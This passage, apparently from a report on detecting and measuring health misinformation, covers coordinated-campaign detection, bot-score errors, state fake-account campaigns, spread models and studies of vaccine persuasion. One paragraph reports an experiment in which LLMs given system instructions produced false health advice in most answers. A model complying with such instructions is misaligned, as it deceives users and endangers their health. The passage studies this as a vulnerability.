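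Regular retraining helps with new rumours, but it needs new labels and can reduce accuracy. When Suprem and colleagues updated their classifiers every month, the classifiers lost so much of what they had learned that they were soon no more accurate than random guessing. Updating every two months worked better.

A detector can also skip posts unlike those in its training data. Suprem and Pu added this option to the version trained on CoAID, and its average F1 score on the other eight datasets rose from 0.60 to 0.66. But the skipped posts still need checking, and in an outbreak they are likely to include the newest rumours.

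Dated labels would make tests fairer. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Accurate COVID-19 Information versus Misinformation* (2023) cites the claim that Donald Trump had COVID-19, which was false in March 2020 and true that October. The facts changed in that case, whereas the virus was airborne all along and only the official verdict on airborne spread changed. A useful record therefore needs the date of the post, the date of the verdict and the evidence behind the verdict. Somebody also has to keep the verdicts up to date. The study started from 12,748 fact-checked claims, and rechecking them all once, at ten minutes a claim, would take one person about a year.

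An "unsettled" category would let an agency track a claim without calling it false. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024), a study of YouTube search results, first gave videos about the origin of COVID-19 their own category, then merged them with neutral and irrelevant videos to make its classifier more accurate. As a result, the classifier didn't treat the laboratory-leak theory as misinformation, but it also couldn't count videos about the theory. Keeping a separate category would preserve that count, but people would have to decide when a claim enters and leaves it. Early in an outbreak, the category might hold most of the claims that matter. If it is too broad, grouping the bioweapon story with the laboratory-leak theory would make the bioweapon story seem more respectable.

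Human review improves precision the most. Suppose reviewers read all 6,700 flagged posts in the first example and judge 95% of both the false and the harmless ones correctly. They would confirm 1,710 false posts and wrongly confirm 245 harmless ones, raising precision from 27% to 87%. At 80 posts an hour, this would take 84 hours, or about a week's work for two people. If the same share of the 1.6 million items that WHO's contractor reviewed each week were flagged, checking them would take more than 33 full-time reviewers, and each language would need its own reviewers.

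Reviewers who see only flagged posts can't find the 200 false posts that the detector missed. To measure recall, they also have to read a random sample of unflagged posts, where they would find about one false post in 470.

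## Finding coordinated campaigns and automated accounts

A worried parent and a paid propagandist can post the same sentence about a vaccine and infertility. A classifier would treat the two posts alike, since a single post rarely shows whether its author meant to deceive. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* that people can hide who they are and what they intend, but their actions usually remain visible. Researchers therefore look for accounts that act together, for example by sharing the same links within seconds of each other or repeating the same wording. A batch of accounts created within the same few days is another sign. Platforms can also see whether accounts share devices or internet addresses, which outsiders mostly can't.

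Coordination between accounts is often innocent, as when a health ministry's regional offices all post the same vaccination notice at the same time. Mannocci and colleagues therefore ask separately whether the accounts in a group are authentic and whether the group does harm. Some protesters in the Arab Spring used inauthentic accounts to avoid government surveillance, but these were largely harmless. Sincere opponents of vaccination who organise to harass nurses would be authentic and harmful.

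Platforms classify coordinated campaigns differently. Facebook's 2019 definition of "coordinated inauthentic behavior" applies only where fake accounts are central to the operation, so it excludes a network of real people who believe the infertility rumour. In 2021 the company added a separate category for mostly authentic users who organise to break its rules and cause harm. Google and Twitter both classed Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign, as an influence or information operation. Reddit considered the material low-quality and one-sided but not against its rules.

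### A small co-sharing network

Suppose an analyst looks at five accounts, A to E, and four links from the discussion of the infertility rumour. The table shows how long each account took to share each link after it first appeared.

| Link | A | B | C | D | E | Accounts sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post on infertility | 0 s | 8 s | 15 s | 40 min | – | 4 |
| Video about a "victim" | 5 s | 0 s | 12 s | – | 3 h | 4 |
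| Petition against the vaccine | 4 s | 9 s | 0 s | – | – | 3 |
| News of a regulator's press conference | 0 s | – | – | 20 s | 35 s | 201 |

The analyst connects two accounts each time they share the same link within 60 seconds. Each pair among accounts A, B and C has three connections. Each pair among A, D and E has only one, from the press conference. Dropping the pairs with one connection leaves A, B and C as a possible coordinated group.

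Many unconnected people share the same breaking news, so sharing it should count for less as a sign of coordination. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) starts from a formula for scientific co-authorship, in which each shared item adds 1 ÷ (number of people sharing it − 1) to a pair's connection. Under this formula, A and B score 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.17, while the press conference gives A and D only 1/200, or 0.005. The paper's own version also replaces the fixed time limit with a weight that shrinks as the gap between two shares grows.

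The analyst can't tell from the network who runs A, B and C. They could be one person's fake accounts, or they could belong to three branches of a campaign group or to three strangers whose software reposts everything from the same website.

Gruzd, Mai and Soares (2022), in *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans’ narrative framing fan the spread*, built a network of this kind from 7,737 public Facebook posts that mentioned Stella Immanuel, a doctor who told a Washington press conference in July 2020 that hydroxychloroquine cured COVID-19. To decide what counted as unusually fast, their software took the 10% of links that people had reshared most quickly and measured how long each took to reach half of its total shares. The median, 71 seconds, became the limit. About a third of the posts met it, and the resulting network had 1,390 pages, groups and profiles with 64,252 connections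 between them.

Some clusters were pro-Trump, QAnon or anti-vaccination groups that promoted the drug. Others were anti-Trump groups sharing CNN and Huffington Post reports on the dangers of the doctor's claims. An agency that treated every cluster as a disinformation campaign would have flagged people warning against the rumour. Gruzd and colleagues say the connections may reflect highly mobilised communities that follow the same news rather than explicit coordination. They also set their time limit from the fastest-shared links in the same collection, so the method will find "unusually" fast sharing in almost any collection.

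*Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022), a study of Facebook's vaccine pages, used a stricter test for coordination. It modelled near-simultaneous and ordinary sharing as overlapping patterns, and connected pages only if the timing of their shares was still unusual after correcting for the number of comparisons.

### How much synchrony is chance?

*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tests whether two accounts post the same links closer together in time than chance would explain. For each link that both accounts share, a program replaces the real posting times with random ones 100 times and counts how often the random gap between the two posts is at least as short as the real one. If this never happens, the pair's p-value for that link is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. That is weak evidence on its own, because about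 10,000 in a million unconnected pairs would look this close by luck. The program therefore also combines the results for all the links a pair has in common.

The result depends heavily on how the random times are chosen. If the program spreads each account's posts evenly over the period when it was active, two unrelated accounts that both post at breakfast time look suspicious. Keeping each account's usual posting hours avoids this. The program can also draw the times from when everybody shared the link, so that a rush to a viral story no longer counts as evidence of coordination, but this hides much of a real campaign's activity too. Iannucci and colleagues tried these versions on 26 known operations and several types of action, such as sharing links or using hashtags. They predicted from their theory that the campaign would be easy to detect in 81%, 54% or 36% of cases, depending on the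 version.

Small groups are harder to find. In their simplified model, a pair of accounts with p-value *p* scores −ln(*p*) − 1, which averages zero for unconnected accounts. One practical test can detect a group of *k* accounts among *n* once the average score within the group exceeds √*n* ÷ (*k* − 1). Among 10,000 accounts, this threshold is about 1.0 for a group of 100 and 5.3 for a group of 20. These scores correspond to a typical p-value of about 13% for pairs in the larger group and 0.2% for pairs in the smaller one.

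The best median F1 score was 62%, for accounts that reposted the same posts. Across all types of action, the median was at most 40%. The program was given the number of accounts to look for, which a real investigator wouldn't know. It also found an unusually dense cluster in nearly every case, including most of those where it missed the campaign. When Iannucci and colleagues combined all types of action, a median of between 4% and 22% of the accounts in the cluster belonged to the operation. Investigators had already caught the 26 operations, so these may be easier to detect than most.

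These results cast doubt on earlier findings about vaccines. *VigDet* (2021) flagged 8,000 of 31,000 accounts tweeting about COVID-19 vaccines as suspicious. The flagged accounts used more hashtags calling the pandemic a hoax, but there was no confirmed list of coordinated accounts to check them against, so the program may partly have found people who agreed with one another. In *COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation Campaigns and Social Media Narratives* (2021), the suspicious group's tweets contained only 5% more misinformation than tweets overall, although two of its accounts had posted identical text and reshared each other's posts.

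### Bot scores and their false alarms

A bot is an account run wholly or partly by software. The best-known detector, Botometer, was a classifier trained on accounts that people had labelled "bot" or "human". It used more than 1,000 features of an account's network, timing, profile and language to calculate a score between 0 and 1. Researchers then chose a threshold and counted every account above it as a bot.

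Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, ran the bot detector Botometer daily for three months on 4,134 accounts. Nearly half belonged to politicians or obvious bots, and the rest came from a collection that Botometer's makers had used to train it, so the test should have been easy. Assuming that 15% of accounts are bots, Botometer had a precision of 59% and a recall of about 20% at a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study had used. In a population of 100,000 accounts, it would catch 3,000 of the 15,000 bots and wrongly flag about 2,100 people as bots.

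The 15% comes from *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), which warns that such estimates depend heavily on the definition of a bot. Twitter's own figure was 5% of the daily users it could show advertisements to, according to Walsh's *Study finds bot detection software isn’t as accurate as it seems*. If 5% of accounts were bots and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to 30%.

Botometer did worse outside the United States. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested it on a mix of German politicians and mostly English-language bots, only 24% of the accounts it flagged were bots. They checked 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged and found automation in one account, which copied its owner's Facebook posts to Twitter. Scores also changed from day to day, and 27% of the newly collected bots were above the threshold on some days and below it on others. A later version of Botometer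 performed better, but Rauchfleisch and Kaiser thought most of their criticisms still applied.

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) argues that Botometer can't measure how common bots are, because choosing the threshold score for calling an account a bot amounts to assuming how many bots there are. An earlier study had estimated that 9.9% of the Twitter followers of German parties were bots. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated it 20 months later with the same threshold and got 51.8%. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts by hand and found no social bots, which they defined as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. In a sample of 500 accounts from discussions of COVID-19 masks, Botometer flagged 29, and they report that none of these was a bot.

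### The claim that half the accounts were bots

In May 2020, Kathleen Carley's team at Carnegie Mellon University announced that nearly half of the Twitter accounts discussing the coronavirus were probably bots. The team had collected more than 200 million tweets. Its software flagged accounts that tweeted more than a person could or that claimed to be in several countries within a few hours, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers* (2020). Carley said the activity "definitely matches the Russian and Chinese playbooks", but that finding out who was behind it would take enormous resources.

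The claim changed as it spread. Fox Business' *Twitter bots propel coronavirus reopening discussion* applied it to users discussing the end of lockdowns, while CBS News' *CMU Researchers* applied it to tweets about "reopening America". Bloomberg's *We Can’t Blame Covid-19 Misinformation on Bots* called the finding "not quite true" and reported that about a dozen outlets had run the story from a press release.

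The team had published no paper, data or code. *Bot Twitter Accounts Discussing COVID-19* (2020), a blog post that collects the criticism, found a more precise version of the claim in a seminar Carley had given in March: about 45% of users were "more than 50% likely to be bots". That doesn't mean 45% were bots. If those users each had a 60% chance of being a bot and everyone else had a 10% chance, the expected share would be about 33%, even if every probability were correct.

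The figures for tweets about reopening are even stranger. "Possibly humans with bot assistants" reportedly wrote 66% of them and definite bots the other 34%, which leaves none for ordinary people. The percentages may refer only to tweets from suspected bots, but this isn't stated in the published summary.

*Who's a Bot? Who's Not?* (Roberts, 2020) describes how Darius Kazemi, a programmer who makes bots, looked for some of the accounts behind such claims. He found neighbourhood clinics using marketing software to post daily reminders about washing hands. These were technically bots, and useful ones. He also described a "grandpa effect", in which people look like bots because they use social media in uncool ways. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, said there was little evidence for the dramatic conclusions even if "bot" meant automated spam. Twitter had an interest in saying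 so, but it also had access to account data that the researchers didn't.

Another study of the pandemic, *Social Bots’ Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter*, classed 22% of accounts as bots. The two studies used different samples, tools and thresholds, so neither figure can confirm or refute the other. Bots took part in the discussion, but their share of it is unknown.

### Governments as sources

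In June 2024, Reuters' *Special Report* revealed that the US military had secretly used fake accounts posing as Filipinos to disparage Chinese medical aid during the pandemic, including face masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. Reuters identified at least 300 such accounts on X, almost all created in the summer of 2020. The military wanted to counter China's influence in the Philippines, and Reuters described the campaign as payback for China's efforts to blame the United States for the pandemic. The campaign also reached other countries in Southeast Asia, Central Asia and the Middle East, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The secret US anti-vax scandal in Philippines is boiling* (2024).

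Sinovac was the first vaccine available in the Philippines. Joel Schectman, one of the reporters, told Democracy Now! that nobody can measure the campaign's effect, but that spreading distrust of the only available vaccine was "incredibly harmful". The Philippine health department asked for an investigation, and the Senate's foreign relations committee held a hearing. According to The Express Tribune, the Pentagon conceded in a document dated 25 June 2024 that it had "made some missteps in our Covid-related messaging" and said it had improved oversight since 2022.

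Reuters found the accounts through descriptions from former officials, not through automated detection. A social listening system could have counted the 300 accounts posing as Filipinos as real, worried Filipinos. Meanwhile, another part of the US government, the CDC, was tracking vaccine rumours at home.

Russian and Chinese operations also targeted health. Gruzd and colleagues cite evidence that Russian, Chinese, Turkish and Iranian outlets openly shared conspiracy theories in Germany, France and Spain. In August 2021 Facebook removed 65 Facebook accounts and 243 Instagram accounts used in a covert operation, which it linked to Fazze, a marketing firm operating mainly from Russia. Some of the accounts' posts claimed that the AstraZeneca vaccine would turn people into chimpanzees. Facebook could identify the firm but not its client, so the case doesn't establish that the Russian government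 ordered the campaign.

Four months later the company, by then renamed Meta, described a network built around "Wilson Edwards", a supposed Swiss biologist who accused the United States of pressuring WHO scientists studying the origin of COVID-19. Chinese state media repeated the accusation before the Swiss embassy said it could find no such citizen. Meta removed more than 600 accounts and linked the network to people in China, including employees of a security company, Sichuan Silence.

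### AI-written posts, fake doctors and AI-run accounts

Repeated wording is now a less reliable sign of coordination, because an LLM can express one claim in many ways and write varied posts for a fake persona, such as a fictional biologist. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) instructed five LLMs to give false answers to health questions. Of the 100 answers, 88 contained disinformation, with four models complying every time and the fifth in eight of 20 cases. The experiment shows how easily those models, which are now old, produced false health advice, but it did not measure how much of it people encounter.

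In late 2025, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported hundreds of videos that used AI to impersonate real doctors and other health figures and steer viewers towards a supplement seller. The people impersonated included David Taylor-Robinson, a specialist in children's health, who was shown giving advice on the menopause. The seller denied any involvement. Full Fact's count is a minimum for one group of videos and does not show how common such videos are. Impersonation of a real doctor is easy to confirm because the doctor can deny making the video. If the doctor is invented, no real person can deny it, but a check of the medical register may expose the name.

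Detectors of AI-run accounts have done well in some tests and poorly in others. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research from 2019 to 2024. It cites one study in which a detector was more than 98% accurate in a controlled test, and another in which up to 29.6% of LLM-assisted bots escaped detection. As with rare false claims, even a good detector can raise many false alarms when AI-run accounts are rare. If 1% of accounts in a vaccine discussion are AI-run and a detector has a recall and specificity of 98%, only about a third of the accounts it flags will be AI-run.

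The test material is also dated. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) uses changes in an account's behaviour over time to look for automation and coordination. Its examples of AI-run accounts come from fox8, a network that mostly promoted cryptocurrency. Researchers discovered fox8 in 2023, partly because some accounts had accidentally posted ChatGPT's stock refusals. A detector that recognises those accounts may miss newer ones that discuss health and don't post such refusals.

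Even a perfect detector of AI-written text wouldn't identify disinformation, because LLMs also have legitimate uses, such as helping a nurse translate vaccine advice into Tagalog, and propagandists can write their posts by hand. To show that a group of AI-run accounts is deceiving people, an investigator needs evidence about who controls them. That evidence usually has to come from the platform or, as in the Philippines, from someone involved.

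## Measuring how far false claims spread and what harm they do

An agency can know who runs a group of accounts without knowing whether their posts did any harm. The harm depends on how many people saw the posts, believed them and then acted differently. Researchers have measured spread far more often than harm, because posts and shares leave a public record and a decision to skip a vaccination usually doesn't.

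### Rumours as epidemics

Epidemiologists often model an outbreak by dividing a population into people who are susceptible to the disease, infected or recovered (the SIR model). For a rumour, the groups are people who haven't posted about it, people who are posting, and people who have lost interest. The *basic reproduction number*, R₀, is the average number of people each early case infects:

R₀ = β ÷ γ

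Here β is the number of people one active poster prompts to start posting each day, and γ is the share of active posters who stop each day. If each poster prompts one new poster every two days (β = 0.5) and stays active for six days on average (γ = 1/6), R₀ is 3. A rumour grows if its R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Growth slows as fewer people are left to recruit. With an R₀ of 3, the number of active posters starts to fall once two-thirds of the population has posted.

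In *The COVID-19 social media infodemic*, Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues (2020) estimated R₀ for five platforms from posts and comments by 3.7 million users between 1 January and 14 February 2020. They counted a user as infected once that user had posted about COVID-19, and fitted both the SIR model and a simpler growth curve. The last column of the table gives the average number of reactions to posts linking to questionable news outlets, divided by the average for posts linking to reliable ones.

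| Platform | R₀, growth curve | R₀, SIR model | Reactions, questionable ÷ reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | 1.4–1.5 | 2.2–2.5 | 3.9 |
| Reddit | 1.4–1.5 | 2.4–2.8 | 0.55 |
| YouTube | 1.6–1.7 | 3.2–3.5 | 0.35 |
| Twitter | 1.7–2.1 | 4.0–5.1 | 0.97 |
| Instagram | 2.0–2.6 | 110–160 | not given |

Every R₀ estimate is above 1, which Cinelli and colleagues take as a sign that an infodemic was possible on all five platforms. They accept that the SIR figure for Instagram is unrealistic. For comparison, measles, one of the most contagious diseases, usually has an R₀ of 12 to 18.

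R₀ was a poor guide to misinformation. Gab, a lightly moderated platform with a mostly far-right audience, had one of the lowest values but gave questionable outlets by far the biggest advantage. Within each platform, posts linking to questionable and reliable outlets increased at the same pace, so there was no sign that unreliable news spread differently.

### Where the comparison with infection fails

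These R₀ values describe all talk about COVID-19, true or false. Doctors who posted corrections counted as infected, as did people who used the search term "imnotavirus", a slogan against anti-Asian racism.

The SIR model also assumes that people catch a topic from one another, but many start posting because of something in the news. *Modelling infodemics on a global scale* (Loru, Delmastro and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of posts EARS collected in 30 countries with COVID-19 deaths. A 1% rise in a country's own deaths was associated with 0.16% more posts, and a 1% rise in deaths elsewhere in its WHO region with 0.26% more. In Canada, the number of posts barely changed with domestic deaths. A model in which Canadians pick up the topic only from other Canadians would miss this pattern.

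News can also revive a topic that seemed to be over. *Covid-19 infodemic reveals new tipping point epidemiology and a revised R formula* (2020) followed about 6,000 linked online communities and found several peaks in their activity about COVID-19, where a standard epidemic model would produce one.

Nobody knows how long a poster stays "infectious", either. If the number of active posters grows by 25% a day, R₀ is 2 if people stay active for four days and 4 if they stay active for 12. Doctors can measure a disease's infectious period by testing patients, but researchers have to infer a rumour's from the same growth curve they are trying to explain.

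People can read a rumour and reject it, or share it as a joke, so R₀ is best treated as a summary of how quickly a topic initially spread.

### The infodemic risk index

Gallotti, Valle and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the risks of "infodemics" in response to COVID-19 epidemics*, tried to measure exposure instead. They collected more than 112 million Twitter messages in 64 languages from 21 January to 10 March 2020 and rated the links in them by the reliability of the website. Their *infodemic risk index* counts each message once for every follower its author has:

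index = followers of accounts posting unreliable links ÷ followers of accounts posting any rated link

It runs from 0 (no exposure to unreliable news) to 1 (nothing else). *Socioeconomic Determinants of the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2026) uses it alongside two related measures, one based on the number of posts and the other on retweets, replies and quotes. The three can give very different answers. Here is a made-up example:

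| | Unreliable links | Reliable links | Unreliable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Followers, added up over posts | 10,000 | 90,000 | 10% |
| Retweets, replies and quotes | 150 | 100 | 60% |

An agency that only counted posts would think unreliable news dominated the conversation, although most of it came from accounts with few followers.

Gallotti and colleagues found that the index generally fell as an epidemic reached a country. In Italy it dropped sharply with the first locally acquired cases, while in the United States it had barely moved by 10 March. They interpret the fall as people turning to better sources when the danger became real. That is plausible, but the index is a ratio, so it can also fall while exposure to misinformation rises. They also report that waves of unreliable news came before waves of infection. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19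 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* (2024) points out that a general wave of talk about COVID-19 in early 2020 might explain this pattern.

Follower counts are a rough measure of views. They leave out people who see a message without following its author, and they include many followers who don't open the app that day. The researchers could rate only about half of the links, and the unrated ones included YouTube videos. The index also treats everything from a reputable newspaper as reliable.

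### From views to behaviour

Even an exact count of a claim's views would not show how many people believed it. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that more American adults were unsure about common vaccine myths than definitely believed them. Belief also doesn't determine behaviour. Tsao and colleagues note that someone who posts that they will get vaccinated may never do so, and that administrative records measure behaviour more directly than online posts.

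Showing a claim to some people and not to others is the most direct way to test whether it changes minds. *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Britain and the United States in September 2020 that randomly assigned people to see either recent misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines or factual information. Relative to the factual information, misinformation reduced the share who would "definitely" accept a vaccine by 6.2 percentage points in Britain (range 3.9 to 8.5) and 6.4 points in the United States (4.0 to 8.8). Misinformation that sounded scientific was associated with larger declines.

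Random assignment means the two groups should have been about equally distrustful initially, so the posts probably caused the difference. But no COVID-19 vaccine was available yet, and the trial measured intentions to get vaccinated rather than actual vaccinations. Participants saw five misleading posts, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association. A typical user might see fewer, and would see them among jokes and family photos. Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, said the study "can't replicate a real-world social media platform environment", as quoted in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine*.

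In *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal*, Pierri, Perry and colleagues (2022) used real-world data without random assignment. They determined the locations of about 1.67 million US Twitter users and calculated the share of each user's vaccine tweets from 4 January to 25 March 2021 that linked to low-credibility websites. They then compared each state's average with its vaccination rate in late March and with survey answers from Facebook users.

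States with more misinformation had lower vaccination rates (a correlation of −0.49). The relationship held after adjusting for factors such as poverty, age and voting. The model predicts that vaccination would be about 20% lower in the states with the most misinformation than in those with the least. In a separate analysis of 548 counties, hesitancy rose with misinformation in Democratic counties and levelled off at about 30% of residents. Many Republican counties were already at that level.

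Pierri and colleagues used a *Granger causality* test to see whether misinformation or hesitancy came first. They forecast a county's hesitancy from its hesitancy over the previous six days, then checked whether adding misinformation from those days improved the forecast. It did, and hesitancy rose about two to six days after misinformation did. At the state level, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052).

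Despite its name, the Granger causality test shows that one thing helps to predict another, not that it causes it. For example, if local television reports that someone fell ill after a vaccination, people may tweet about it that evening and change their survey answers later in the week. Pierri and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't establish causation and that hesitant people may post more misinformation. They also measured what people shared, not what they saw. *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets* gets closer to measuring exposure by using retweets between counties to estimate which counties anti-vaccine posts reached, but it still relies on observed differences between counties.

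### Exposure times persuasion

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined experiments with data on real audiences. They defined a story's impact as the number of people who see it multiplied by how much it changes their intentions. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes the method.

In randomised experiments, researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured the effect on their intention to get vaccinated. A separate group rated the headlines for plausibility, political leaning and other qualities. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested the vaccine was bad for people's health. Once the researchers took this into account, whether the headline was true made no difference, according to CIDRAP's *Study*.

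Allen and colleagues then used ratings from ordinary people and language software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that were widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. Facebook supplied the view counts. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. The *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination received 54.9 million views.

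Seeing a false claim lowered vaccination intentions by about 1.5 percentage points. Flagged links averaged 0.037 views for each of the roughly 233 million US Facebook users, which implies an average drop of about 0.06 points (0.037 × 1.5), close to the study's own estimate of 0.05. The study estimated that unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccine lowered intentions by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much. Each of these stories was typically less persuasive than a flagged one, but people saw them far more often.

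In Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), Allen gave a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" that about 3 million more people might have been vaccinated without the unflagged stories. A 2.28-point reduction across all 233 million users would be 5.3 million people, so Allen presumably allowed for some people whose intentions changed but whose behaviour didn't.

The ratio of 46 depends on several assumptions. The researchers made predictions for about 100 times as many headlines as they tested. Multiplying by views assumes that the tenth worrying story someone sees is as persuasive as the first. The data covered only links, so it missed false claims in posts without links. Facebook was also limiting the spread of posts that fact-checkers had flagged. Those posts would probably have had more views otherwise, so the finding is not a reason to give up fact-checking.

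Some of the unflagged stories may have been false, since fact-checkers can't examine everything. Others may have reported real side effects that readers were entitled to weigh. The 46-fold difference is in vaccination intentions, and whether all of it counts as harm depends partly on values. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, the unflagged stories would still have had a larger effect than the flagged ones.

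### Which claims to rank first

Suppose one claim changes the minds of 2% of its 10,000 viewers, and another changes the minds of 0.5% of its 5 million viewers. The first is four times as persuasive per viewer, but it changes only 200 minds while the second changes 25,000.

Monitors should therefore look at audience size first. Audiences vary much more than persuasiveness does, by a factor of 500 in this example. An agency can also often get a view count within hours, while measuring persuasiveness takes an experiment. The number of posts is a poor substitute for view counts, particularly if it leaves out retweets, as EARS did.

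How fast a claim's views are growing also matters, because a claim that already has 5 million views has done much of its harm. Within three days, a claim with 200,000 views that doubles daily will overtake one that stays at a million.

The agency can then read the most-viewed items and rate how strongly each one suggests that the vaccine is dangerous. An LLM could rate them first, if the agency checks its ratings against people's. Fact-checking should come after this ranking, because a system that begins by discarding everything true would discard the *Tribune* story. Allen similarly recommends that platforms prioritize reviewing content from accounts with the most followers.

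A claim's audience and persuasiveness do not measure how badly it can hurt the people who act on it. The next table adds a rumour that drinking methanol cures the disease. The table's death rates are invented.

| Claim | Viewers | Share changed | People changed | Deaths per 1,000 changed | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine contains microchips | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
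| "Healthy" person dies after vaccine | 5,000,000 | 0.5% | 25,000 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Methanol cures the disease | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 100 | 20 |

The methanol rumour should come first even though its audience is small. An agency could keep a short list of claims that always get immediate attention, such as advice to swallow poison or stop taking insulin, and rank all other claims by audience size.

### Cause or symptom?

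Some researchers doubt that misinformation changes behaviour much and see it mainly as a symptom of distrust. They argue that people who already distrust doctors or the government look for claims that justify staying away, and would stay away without them. If that is right, removing the claims will achieve little, and agencies should work on earning trust.

Several findings fit this view. KFF reports that people without a health care provider they trust are generally more likely to believe vaccine myths. In its statement, the American Psychological Association concludes from experiments that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions. In one experiment, false information about COVID-19 slightly reduced willingness to get vaccinated but changed no other intention. The correlation that Pierri and colleagues found could also arise if distrust caused both the tweets and the refusals.

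However, distrust can't easily explain the result of a randomised trial. Small effects also add up when the audience is large, as Allen's estimates illustrate. Critics can answer that people choose what they read outside experiments, so most readers of a sceptical story may have already decided against the vaccine. That is a good objection for an obscure anti-vaccine website, but a weaker one for the *Tribune* story, which reached more than a fifth of US Facebook users.

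Misinformation may also create some of the distrust. *Understanding COVID‐19 misinformation and vaccine hesitancy in context*, a 2020 interview study in the English city of Bradford, found that false stories left residents confused, distressed and mistrustful, and that people who felt this way were less inclined to get vaccinated. Interviews can't establish whether the misinformation or the distrust came first.

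Events in Samoa show how hard it is to separate the harm done by false claims from the effects of other causes. In July 2018 two children died after nurses mistakenly mixed measles vaccine with a muscle relaxant instead of water. Parents had a real reason for distrust, and anti-vaccine campaigners increased it by using the deaths in posts on Facebook. Vaccination coverage fell to 31%, but not all of the fall was due to refusal, because the government had also suspended the vaccine for months. An outbreak that began in September 2019 caused more than 5,000 cases and 83 deaths in a country of 200,000 people, according to *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland*.

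The best recent evidence on behaviour comes from the United States. At a White House briefing on 22 September 2025, officials told pregnant women to avoid acetaminophen (paracetamol, sold as Tylenol) because of a supposed link with autism, and promoted leucovorin as a treatment for autism. The review *Paracetamol in pregnancy* concludes that the warning contradicted the major medical organisations and misrepresented the best evidence.

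Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026) describes how Jeremy Faust of Harvard and Michael Barnett of Brown compared prescribing after the briefing with the levels predicted from earlier trends. Their data included 88,857 emergency department visits by pregnant patients, according to HealthDay. From the briefing to 7 December, acetaminophen orders for these patients were about 10% below the predicted level, and in the first month they were 16% below it. New leucovorin prescriptions for children aged 5 to 17 were 71% above their predicted level.

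epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that acetaminophen orders for women of the same age who weren't pregnant didn't change significantly, and nor did orders for the comparison drugs. A general change in emergency care would probably have affected these as well, so the briefing is the likeliest cause. In a separate analysis of Google searches over the two weeks after the briefing, searches pairing acetaminophen with autism or pregnancy were more than 13 times above the expected level. An agency that judged the effect on behaviour by search volume would have greatly overestimated it.

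The records show that a misleading health claim can change hospital care within weeks, but they don't show whether patients refused the drug or doctors stopped offering it, or what pregnant women took at home. This claim came from the president and senior health officials, and many people will have acted on it because they trusted the speakers, so the same claim from an anonymous account might have changed very little.

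## What health agencies and platforms do after an alert

An alert means only that people are posting more about a topic. A health agency still has to find out why, whether it could affect anyone's health, and who could respond. WHO and UNICEF divide the work into six steps: choose a question, select data sources, analyse them together, develop recommendations, write an *insights report*, then distribute it and track how people use it. An insights report is a short document that describes the main narratives, rates the risk of each and recommends action.

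### From an alert to a report

The question must be one that a health programme can act on. For example, the manual suggests asking what worries pregnant women about Zika, and advises against asking how many pieces of misinformation exist about bananas causing COVID-19.

Analysts then check whether the topic appears in other sources. In one of the manual's examples, a rumour log shows that many people believe antibiotics cure COVID-19. The belief also appears in two other sources, and mentions have risen sharply since the last report, so the team rates the risk as moderate. It recommends updating the answers that health workers give, sharing a rebuttal with fact-checkers, and working with the pharmacists' association, because some people have easily obtained antibiotics through pharmacists.

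A low-risk narrative barely circulates in the country and doesn't seem to affect behaviour. The manual's example of a high-risk narrative is about flu vaccination in pregnancy. In it, a new scientific paper confirms that flu vaccines can affect menstrual cycles, a family sues over a miscarriage, and a prominent obstetrician advises women to wait until after the birth to get vaccinated. Very few pregnant women are getting vaccinated. Like the *Chicago Tribune* story, this narrative starts with accurate information.

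Volume can be misleading at this stage. A rumour that refugees aren't eligible for a vaccine may circulate only among refugees, yet stop many of them from seeking it. During the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa, people in Europe and North America posted a great deal about a disease they were very unlikely to catch. Audience size is therefore more useful for comparing claims within one population than across several.

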